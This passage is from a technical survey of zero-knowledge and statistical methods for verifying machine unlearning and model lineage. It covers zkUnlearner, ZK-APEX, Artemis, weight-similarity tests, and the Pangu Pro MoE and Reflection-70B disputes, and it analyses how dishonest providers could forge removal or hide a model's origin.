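                C0 = Com(W0),  C* = Com(W*),  CD = Com(D),  CU = Com(U),
                no record is in both D and U,
                W* = T(W0, D) }
```

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) presents a protocol based on this idea. The provider keeps one list of hashed training records and another of hashed removed records. After every update, it publishes hashes of the model, the training state and both lists. When it adds data, it proves that it ran the agreed training function and that none of the new records is on the removed list. When it removes data, it proves that it moved the records from one list to the other and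 ran the agreed unlearning function.

The patient then receives a short chain of hashes showing that her record is on the removed list. The provider has already proved that the lists don't overlap, so her record can't be in the training data. She or an auditor must also check every later update, because the provider could add her record again.

Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that a provider can't show it removed a record and later train on it undetected. But their security definition covers only the lists. The protocol would satisfy that definition even if everyone agreed on an unlearning function that returned the model unchanged. The proof's guarantee about the weights therefore depends entirely on the agreed function.

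The experiments covered three functions on a linear regression with 100 records of 10 features, removing 10 records. Proving full retraining took almost five minutes. For a small neural network with four hidden units, proving the original training alone took 24 minutes. These times reflect general-purpose tools from 2022 more than the protocol. Even with VeriLoRA, re-proving a long fine-tuning run could take weeks on one GPU, so a vendor would have to handle deletion requests in groups. It could also split the data, train a separate adapter on each part and retrain only the adapter whose part held the patient's notes.

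### Masks and random batches

In *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the committed dataset never changes. The trainer commits to a list of bits, one per record, and the proof multiplies each record's contribution to the gradient by its bit, so a record with bit 0 contributes nothing. The commitment hides which records the trainer has removed and how many. To stop the trainer from restoring a record, each new list is the bitwise AND of the old list and the requested list. For example, 1101 combined with 1110 gives 1100, and no later request can turn the zeros back into ones. The trainer can also mask single features, such as the pixels that show a face. The masks increase the size of the circuit by 0.2% to 1.6%.

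Zero-knowledge proofs of training leave no tolerance for a forged log to exploit, but a trainer can still forge the removal of a record by choosing its batches. It retrains on batches that exclude the record but have gradients similar to those of the batches that contained it. The proof is valid because the trainer ran those steps, but the record still influenced the choice of batches, and the new weights end up near the old ones.

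Wang and colleagues therefore don't let the trainer choose the batches. A verifiable random function determines them instead. It works like a hash with a secret key and also produces a proof that each output is correct. With 256 records and batches of 10, a trainer free to choose could search about 10^17 possible batches at each step, while the random function leaves 26 per pass through the data. However, the trainer holds the key and may compute the outputs at any time before the unlearning run, so it could try several keys, as a vendor could try several seeds in fine-tuning.

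Wang and colleagues say the earlier protocol works only when each step uses the whole dataset, but Eisenhofer and colleagues used one record per step in their experiments. However, the protocol doesn't specify who picks the random seed, which gives a dishonest provider the same opportunity.

Random batches don't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the removed record, as hospital data often will, since doctors paste old notes into new ones. Wang and colleagues propose a proof that compares the gradient of every record in a batch with that of the removed record and flags those that are too similar. They leave open what to do with the flagged records. Removing a near-copy might mean deleting another patient's data without her consent, and someone could use removal requests to strip legitimate data from a model.

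### Proving a faster algorithm

The other two functions that Eisenhofer and colleagues tested only approximate retraining. One of them, amnesiac unlearning, stores the update that each record caused and later subtracts it. For example, a model might have one weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway to each record's value. Record A, with value 4, moves the weight to 2, and record B, with value 6, then moves it to 4. Subtracting A's update of 2 leaves 2, but training on B alone would have given 3. The results differ because A also changed the starting point for B's update. A proof that the vendor ran amnesiac unlearning correctly would certify the weight of 2.

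*ZK-APEX* (Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues, 2025) uses a method designed to suit both the model and the proof system. It covers the case where a company ships a model to phones, each of which fine-tunes it on private data. The company later has to remove some of its own training data, and each phone must prove that it has updated its private version. The same would happen if the lab behind W0 had to remove records and the hospital vendor had to update its model accordingly.

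The company estimates which weights matter most for the data it wants to remove and publishes a list of 4% of the weights in the feed-forward layers. The phone sets those weights to zero. This also makes the model worse at the phone's own task, so the phone adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. The best adjustment depends on a matrix that estimates how strongly changes to each pair of weights affect the loss on the phone's data. The phone proves that the adjustment solves the resulting equations, which takes far less work than proving any training.

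| System | What the proof covers | Model | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Retraining without 10 of 100 records | Linear regression | 4 min 58 s | 1 min 48 s |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Subtracting the recorded updates | Linear regression | 2 min 18 s | 49 s |
| Eisenhofer and colleagues | Training in reverse on the removed records | Linear regression | 53 s | 20 s |
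| Wang and colleagues | One masked training step on 50 records | Network with 4 inputs, 4 hidden units and 4 outputs | 0.94 s | 0.2 s |
| Maheri and colleagues | Zeroing listed weights and compensating | ViT-B/16, an image classifier with about 86 million weights | 2 hours | 10 min |

Maheri and colleagues estimate that proving full retraining of the same classifier would take 25 million hours, but they extrapolated this from small pieces of a general-purpose circuit, and newer training proofs are much faster. On the images that the company wanted removed, unlearning cut accuracy from 89.5% to 50.2%, close to the 50.1% of a retrained model, while accuracy on the phone's own task stayed at about 81%. An attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data scored 50.2 after the unlearning, where 50 is chance, but this is weak evidence of removal because the attack scored only 54 before.

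Maheri and colleagues state that their proof guarantees the procedure and that only experiments can assess the forgetting. The procedure has a weak point too. The phone commits to its sensitivity matrix C, but none of the published constraints ties C to the phone's data. A dishonest phone can choose C to get almost any adjustment it wants, as a case with one zeroed weight and one remaining weight shows:

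```
Zeroed weight: 2 becomes 0, so δ1 = −2      Remaining weight: 3 becomes 3 + δ2
The proof checks  C21·δ1 + C22·δ2 = 0,  so  δ2 = 2·C21/C22

C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]           δ2 = 1       new weight 4
C = [[13, 3.5], [3.5, 1]]      δ2 = 7       new weight 10
```

Both matrices are valid sensitivity matrices, so the phone could choose C in a way that uses the remaining weights to restore what the company had asked it to remove. Proving that C comes from the phone's data would prevent this, but would require proofs of gradients over perhaps a thousand examples, which the method was designed to avoid.

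### When the provider keeps a copy

If the hospital vendor copies the old weights and the patient's notes to another disk and then follows any of these protocols honestly, it sends the same messages as if it had made no copy, so no verifier can detect the copy. Proofs of erasure exist for small devices. The verifier fills the device's whole memory with random data and asks for it back. This works only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has, and a vendor can always keep the copy on a disk the verifier doesn't know about.

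Proofs can still limit how the vendor uses the copy. Maheri and colleagues leave deletion of the old model out of scope and instead require all later predictions to refer to the new commitment. If the hospital demands an inference proof against C* with each reply, the vendor can't use the old model to answer, but it can still use that model wherever nobody asks for a proof.

The copy can also affect later models. The vendor could register a fake patient and add the notes again under her name. In Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol, every record carries an identifier, so the same text from another person counts as a new record. A public log of everything added would expose exact repeats, but they point out that an honest user might have the same data. The vendor could also use the archived model to write synthetic notes in the style of the deleted ones for its next training set. These notes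 would be in D and not in U, so the training proof would verify.

With *zkUnlearner*, the vendor even has to keep the patient's notes. Each proof refers to the original commitment, so the vendor needs every committed record to produce it, including the removed ones. The check for near-copies also requires the removed record's gradient at every step. A different circuit could remove the first requirement by recomputing a record's hash only if its bit is 1 and accepting a stored hash otherwise. The vendor could then delete the notes, along with the random string that hides them in the hash, and still prove later updates.

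## Showing which model another model came from

Every proof described so far starts from a base model whose identity nobody questions. Outside such arrangements, people mostly have to take the publisher's word for a model's origin. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which presents a tool for testing the ancestry of published models, reports 2.9 million repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The site's field for naming a base model is optional and unchecked, and an earlier survey found that over 60% of models there name no parent.

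*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to lie about a model's origin. One adversary fine-tunes a stolen model and hides where it came from. Another claims credit for someone else's model by presenting a false parent.

### Descent and closeness

A model W* descends from W0 if somebody computed W* by a process that started from W0. A difference proof shows that the two models' weights are close, but not how either model was computed. Closeness is also symmetric. If W* − W0 is [[3, 4], [6, 8]], then W0 − W* is [[−3, −4], [−6, −8]], which has the same rank, norm and number of non-zero entries. Anyone who can open both commitments can therefore prove the difference in either direction.

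The relation that includes rounding, W* = round(W0 + BA), is not quite symmetric, because BF16 numbers are twice as far apart just above 1 as just below it. For example, adding 0.006 to a weight of 255/256 and rounding gives 1, but subtracting 0.006 from 1 and rounding gives 254/256. With millions of weights, some entries will probably fail when the equation is run backwards. A forger can still invent a parent for a public model by altering a single row of one matrix. Any change to one row has rank 1, and if the differences are exact in BF16, the equation holds in both directions.

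Dated commitments can show which model came first. Suppose the lab enters C0 in a public log in January and C* first appears in March. The lab then had W0 before anyone had committed to W*. But a thief who commits to an unreleased model before its owner does will have the earlier date, so a lab should commit before it gives anyone access. A log entry shows only that the weights existed by that date, and they could be much older. To show that W* is new, the vendor could give a training proof whose random seed comes from a public draw held in March. If the seed affects the result, nobody could have computed W* before the draw.

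How strongly closeness indicates origin depends on the limit. A norm limit above about 1.4 times the size of the weights allows even independently trained models. A rank limit of 8 on a 768 × 768 matrix is far stricter. Even if each entry of an independent matrix has only 8 unpredictable bits, and each of the 12,288 numbers in B and A is allowed 32 bits, the chance that the matrix is within a rank-8 change of W0 is below 2^−4,000,000.

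Two models that pass a tight limit almost certainly share an origin. But the proof doesn't show whether W* came from W0, W0 came from W*, or both are rank-4 adaptations of a third, undisclosed model.

### Chains of updates

Suppose a clinic takes the hospital vendor's model W1 and adapts it again to get W2. The total change is the sum of the two changes, and so are the limits:

| Limit on each update | After two updates | After n updates |
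|---|---|---|
| Rank at most 8 | Rank at most 16 | Rank at most 8n |
| Norm at most ε | Norm at most 2ε | Norm at most nε |
| At most k changed weights | At most 2k | At most nk |

These are worst cases. The changes (3, 4) and (4, −3) each have norm 5, but their sum (7, 1) has norm 7.1, not 10. A hundred updates of norm ε in unrelated directions end about 10ε from the start, but the table allows 100ε. An auditor therefore learns more from one proof against C0 than from adding up the limits of a hundred separate proofs.

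The clinic may be unable to give that direct proof, because the lab licensed W0 only to the vendor. It can instead prove its own step from C1 to C2 and pass on the vendor's proof of the step from C0 to C1. If the vendor and the clinic had used different weights for C1, they would together hold two openings of one commitment, which binding makes infeasible. Recursion can then merge the two proofs into one and hide C1.

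If both companies merged their adapters into BF16 weights, the total change is a rank-16 matrix plus the error from two roundings. The combined proof must either allow for both errors or use W1 to check each rounding separately.

Other common operations break these limits, but most of them have exact relations of their own:

```
Merging        W* = α·W1 + (1 − α)·W2        (before rounding)
Pruning        W*_i · (W*_i − W0_i) = 0      for every weight i
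Quantisation   |W0_i − s·q_i| ≤ s/2          for every weight i,

with integer q_i and scale s
```

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so a model can have several parents. If W1 and W2 both lie within ε of W0, so does any weighted average of them, but the limits on the rank of their changes from W0 add up. If the parents come from unrelated base models whose weights have equal norms, an even merge lies about 0.7 times that norm from each parent, so no tight limit on its distance from either can hold. A verifier with commitments to both parents and the merged model can instead check the merging equation directly. The prover opens each commitment at the same random point, and a range check allows for rounding.

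Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. If the weights are normally distributed, zeroing the half with the smallest magnitudes gives a change whose norm is about 27% of the model's, and the change usually has full rank. A relation that requires every weight to be either unchanged or zero fits pruning much better than one that limits the norm or rank of the change. It must also cap the number of zeros, since otherwise an all-zero model would count as a pruned version of every other model.

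Quantisation has the same loophole. A prover free to choose the scale s can pick one so large that every weight rounds to zero, so the policy has to fix the rule for choosing s. The size of the change also depends on the format. If the largest weight in a column is four times the column's standard deviation, rounding to 8 bits changes the weights by about 1% of their norm and rounding to 4 bits by about 16%.

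Distillation trains one model to imitate another model's outputs, often from fresh random weights. A student trained from fresh weights ends up with weights as far from the teacher's as any unrelated model's. *Training Leaves Traces* tested this on small language models. Students agreed with their teachers more often after distillation, but they scored 0.002 on a measure of shared ancestry where identical models score 1, about the same as unrelated models. To prove distillation, a vendor would need an inference proof for the teacher's replies and a training proof that uses those replies as its dataset.

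### Making the proofs refer to the same weights

Suppose the auditor holds a difference proof for C0 and C*, and the hospitals hold inference proofs for their summaries. Together, these show that an approved adaptation wrote the summaries only if both kinds of proof refer to the same C*, or if the vendor proves that their different commitments contain the same weights. Either can be difficult because proof systems use different commitment schemes, primes and weight encodings.

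The link can also be missing. *ZK-SR117* (2026) presents a design for proving statistics about a bank's lending model. The design calls for a separate commitment to the weights, but the prototype uses EZKL, a tool that builds the weights into the circuit. A valid proof therefore shows only that a circuit built from some set of weights produced the statistic. The bank examiner can check that later proofs use the same verifying key, but has no commitment to the weights to compare with the one in a difference proof.

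The obvious remedy is to recompute the commitment inside the proof. This means proving a hash or an elliptic-curve operation over every weight, which can take longer than proving the model's own computation. *Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) reports that for some larger models these checks took more than 90% of the prover's time.

Commit-and-prove systems avoid the recomputation by showing that part of a proof's witness matches a commitment made elsewhere. Most proof systems already commit to their witness internally, so commit-and-prove systems compare that internal commitment with the external one. An earlier method, Lunar, needs extra proofs whenever the weights are in a different order inside the proof. For the image classifier MobileNet, it needs 20 proofs to shift values into place and 20 to link them.

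Artemis instead treats the weights as a polynomial's coefficients and compares two evaluations at a random point β. The prover first commits to the weights it uses inside the proof, then receives β:

```
Weights (3, 4, 6, 8) stand for 3 + 4X + 6X² + 8X³, modulo 97.   β = 5

Inside the proof, from the last weight to the first:
   8  →  6 + 5·8 = 46  →  4 + 5·46 = 234 = 40  →  3 + 5·40 = 203 = 9
Outside, the prover opens C* at 5:   9                     accept

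If the proof used 9 as the last weight:
   9  →  51  →  4 + 5·51 = 259 = 65  →  3 + 5·65 = 328 = 37     reject
```

This takes one multiplication and one addition per weight. As in the rank test, the unmasked value 9 would leak information about the weights. Lycklama and colleagues note that an earlier system, VerITAS, is not zero-knowledge because of a leak of this kind. In Artemis, the prover adds a random mask to both evaluations. A second random challenge, which multiplies the weights' part, stops the prover from using different masks to hide a mismatch.

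For the image classifier VGG, the method cut the overhead of the commitment check from 11.5x to 1.1x. It can also check several commitments at once by combining them with powers of the second challenge, so a difference proof could verify W0 and W* against their commitments together.

Artemis requires an external commitment that supports addition, because the verifier has to add the mask to it. KZG and Hyrax qualify, but a plain Merkle root doesn't. The hash-based commitments of FlashProve and *Sable* would need a different link, and evaluations from a proof modulo a 31-bit prime can't be compared directly with those from a proof modulo a 255-bit prime.

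If the vendor's inference system reuses one commitment to the model's weights, the vendor would need to prove only once per model that this commitment and C* contain the same weights. Even a proof that took hours would then add little work per reply. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the paper on SLP, describes a prototype that commits to the weights at registration and opens the same commitment in every later proof. The prototype generates its own KZG parameters, so a real deployment would need parameters from a public ceremony.

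Some systems avoid the problem by making every proof refer to the same commitments from the start. In ZkAudit, described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the provider commits to its data and weights, proves that training produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about the same two commitments. *ZKPROV* similarly ties a single query's answer to the commitments used in its proofs about the weight differences and the dataset.

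### Signed records and secure hardware

Four other kinds of evidence can support a claim of descent, and they differ in whom the verifier has to trust:

| Evidence | What the verifier must trust | What the verifier must see | Does it show direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference proof | The cryptography and the publisher of C0 | Two commitments and the limit | Only with dated commitments |
| Signed record | The signer's honesty | The record, and the files if it lists file hashes | Yes, if the record is true |
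| Secure hardware | The chip maker, the program and the machine's physical security | A signed report from the chip | Yes, if the program records its inputs |
| Statistical test on weights | The test's calibration | Both models' weights | Rarely |
| Statistical test on outputs | The test's calibration and the server's honesty | The probabilities the models give to chosen texts | Sometimes |

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes a model-signing tool that hashes every file of a model and signs the list of hashes. If the publisher signs with Sigstore, a public signing service, a log also records the signature and when it was made. The signature lets a user check that a download is the publisher's version, but not how the publisher made the model.

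A supply-chain attestation is a signed statement that a named builder produced one file from other listed files by a given process. The software industry has standard formats for this, such as in-toto and SLSA, and a vendor could use one to state that W* came from W0 and a certain dataset. The statement is only as reliable as the builder that signs it, and the vendor may run the builder itself.

Signatures take almost no computation and cover any process, including distillation and merges with many parents. They also provide the dates that difference proofs lack. Since the hospital vendor won't publish its files, it should sign hiding commitments instead of plain file hashes.

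Secure hardware requires trust in the chip instead of the vendor. A trusted execution environment isolates a program from the rest of the machine, and the chip signs a report that contains a hash of the program. The vendor could run its fine-tuning in this environment, using a program that reads weights matching C0 and data matching CD, trains the model, and includes C* in the signed report. This is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof of training, since the chips do the ordinary computation with some overhead for encryption.

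The auditor has to trust that nobody has extracted the chip's signing key. The vendor owns the machine and can attach equipment to it, so physical attacks matter more here than in a cloud service run by a third party. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a cheap device on the memory bus to extract Intel's signing keys from a server. Someone with such a key can sign reports for programs that never ran.

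### Statistical tests on the weights

If nobody kept records during training, an investigator can still compare the finished models. The tests below look for traces of the original model that survive fine-tuning and that independent training doesn't reproduce.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 MB of a model with 7 billion weights instead of the full 15 GB. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape and compares four features: how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, the short vectors used in normalisation, the sampled weights themselves, and the largest singular values of some matrices. A simple statistical model turns these into a probability of shared descent. A probability above 0.9 is reported as a match, and one between 0.5 and 0.9 as inconclusive.

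Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on models whose parents the publishers had documented. All 13 true pairs scored at least 0.94, and all 107 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.66. The sample is small, though. Even if the unrelated pairs were independent, the true false-match rate could be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence, and they aren't fully independent because they share models. Bin Adil and Aamir also state that no pair fell into the inconclusive range, but 0.66 lies inside it.

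The tool can also recover the proportions in which models were merged. Each sampled weight of a merged model is nearly a weighted average of the corresponding weights in its parents, with the same proportions throughout, so a least-squares fit can estimate them. For Monarch-7B, whose author had published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The investigator has to supply the right list of candidate parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent and included its grandparents, the fit gave one grandparent a share of 0.44, which did not correspond to any actual merge.

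A thief can disguise a copied model by shuffling the hidden units of each layer, which rearranges the weights without changing the outputs. *Training Leaves Traces*, by Thakur and Khoury, compares models using the product of the two matrices in each feed-forward block, one leading into the hidden units and the other leading out. Shuffling the units doesn't change this product. Even independently trained models share a component of it along the identity matrix, so the method subtracts that component before comparing.

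On small GPT-2-style models, the scores of true descendants and other models were far apart:

| Relation to the original | Average score |
|---|---|
| Stored at 8-bit or 6-bit precision | 0.999 |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 0.998 |
| Trained further for one pass through the data | 0.980 |
| 30% to 70% of weights deleted | 0.937 |
| Distilled from the original | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 0.003 |

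The method separated all 21 true pairs from all 24 others. Public models descended from Llama 2 scored between 0.336 and 0.996, while seven independent models of the same shape scored at most 0.0004. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It comes from ranking a suspect model against known unrelated models, and with seven of them it only limits the false-alarm rate to one in eight. Someone can also hide a model's descent by training the similarity away. In a test on small networks, pushing the score down to the threshold raised the loss of performance by only 1.5%.

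Both tests are symmetric, like a difference proof. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, get the direction from a third model of the same family. Different fine-tuning runs move a parent's weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the family looks different from the parent's position than from a child's:

```
Parent P = (0, 0)     child A = (1, 0)     third model W = (0, 1)

From P:  directions to A and W are (1, 0) and (0, 1)       cosine 0
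From A:  directions to P and W are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1)     cosine 0.71
```

The test labels the model with the lower cosine as the parent. On 176 language models from 16 families, it picked the right direction 95.3% of the time with one third model as a witness and 99.4% when it averaged over all available witnesses. Most errors came from children whose change was small compared with the witness's. The answers used to score the test come from the publishers' own descriptions on Hugging Face, the kind of claim the test is meant to check.

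Li and colleagues leave deliberate tampering out of scope, but it can reverse the test's result. Averaging A and W in the example gives M = (0.5, 0.5). The directions from M to P and W have cosine 0, while the directions from P to M and W have cosine 0.71, so the test wrongly concludes that M is the parent of P. In a family of ten fine-tuned models whose changes are equally large and unrelated, the average of all ten would look like the base model's parent, whichever of the ten served as the witness. Anyone can compute that average from public files, so a date is still needed to establish which model came first.

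These tests require the weights, which the hospital vendor keeps secret. But the statistics are mostly sums and products, so the vendor could prove the result of a test on its committed weights. The auditor would choose the test and the witnesses.

### Tests on outputs, and watermarks

Some tests need only a model's outputs. Li and colleagues ran one such test, developed by Nikolić and colleagues, on their 176 models. It found 146 of 160 true descendants and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs. Even at that rate, comparing one model with every repository on Hugging Face would give about 1,200 false alarms. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) returns a set of possible sources instead of one, designed to contain all the true sources with high probability.

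In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues try to recover a whole family tree of models, including which model came from which, using the probabilities that the models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and its descendants keep part of the increase. Suppose a base model is fine-tuned on mathematics, and the resulting model is then fine-tuned on translation. The translation model assigns higher probabilities than its parent to translation examples only, but higher probabilities than the base model to both kinds of example. The method scores every ordered pair of models by how closely it matches the parent-child pattern, then finds the tree with the highest total score.

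The method was tested on 25 trees of seven or nine models. It found the right parent for 74% of models when the test texts were the actual training examples, and for 56% when they were fresh examples of the same kind. Guessing that every model came straight from the base would be right for 32%. The method is too inaccurate to support an accusation, though it could tell an auditor where to look. The investigator also needs to know the base model and all the fine-tuning tasks, and to have every model in the tree. A server could also report false probabilities, but an inference proof would prevent this.

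A developer who plans ahead can watermark a model's weights. LineageMark (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) lets each contributor to a chain of models embed a mark with a secret key, and later contributors can add theirs without erasing the earlier ones. A contributor can check for its own mark in a descendant without the original model. The method doesn't recover the order in which the contributors worked.

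### Pangu Pro MoE and Reflection-70B

In July 2025, an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the group plotted how the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs. Huawei denied the claim, and the group's analysis later disappeared from its repository.

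Both companies had published their weights, so the models could be compared without a zero-knowledge proof. The comparison was still difficult because Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture of experts and Qwen2.5-14B isn't, so many of their matrices don't match in shape. That rules out an ordinary difference proof and the tests that compare weights position by position. The remaining evidence is a similarity between curves. A correlation above the usual range is a reason to investigate, but the range came from a limited set of pairs, so it doesn't show how often unrelated models reach 0.927. *modelDNA* wouldn't provide an independent check, because it takes its main signal from the same group's method.

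Huawei had a harder task, because it needed to prove that its model did not come from Qwen. A large difference between the two models' weights can't prove this, because shuffling a model's hidden units also produces a large difference. Huawei could have published dated commitments to its random starting weights and to regular checkpoints during training. It could later have proved some of the training steps or let a neutral party re-run them. Signed records alone would still have required trusting Huawei. Secure hardware would also have helped less than usual, because Huawei designs the chips on which it trains its Pangu models.

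Reflection-70B's developer released it in September 2024 as a record-breaking fine-tune of Llama 3.1. Users then subtracted the weights of Meta's models from the released ones and reported that the model looked like a LoRA fine-tune of the older Llama 3. Bin Adil and Aamir cite this as a case in which comparing weights discredited the publisher's claims. When weights are public and their shapes match, subtraction shows whether the change has low rank and which of two candidate bases is closer. If the developer had kept the weights secret, a difference proof against a commitment to Llama 3.1 could have settled the same question, and a tight limit on the difference would have exposed the wrong base.

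No test of ancestry could have checked the benchmark scores. Other people couldn't reproduce them with the released weights, the developer blamed a faulty upload, and some users suspected that the public demonstration was passing requests to another company's model. A commitment published with the announcement would have settled which weights the claims were about. A proof of the benchmark scores for those weights would have tested the headline result, and inference proofs would have shown whether the demonstration ran the same model.
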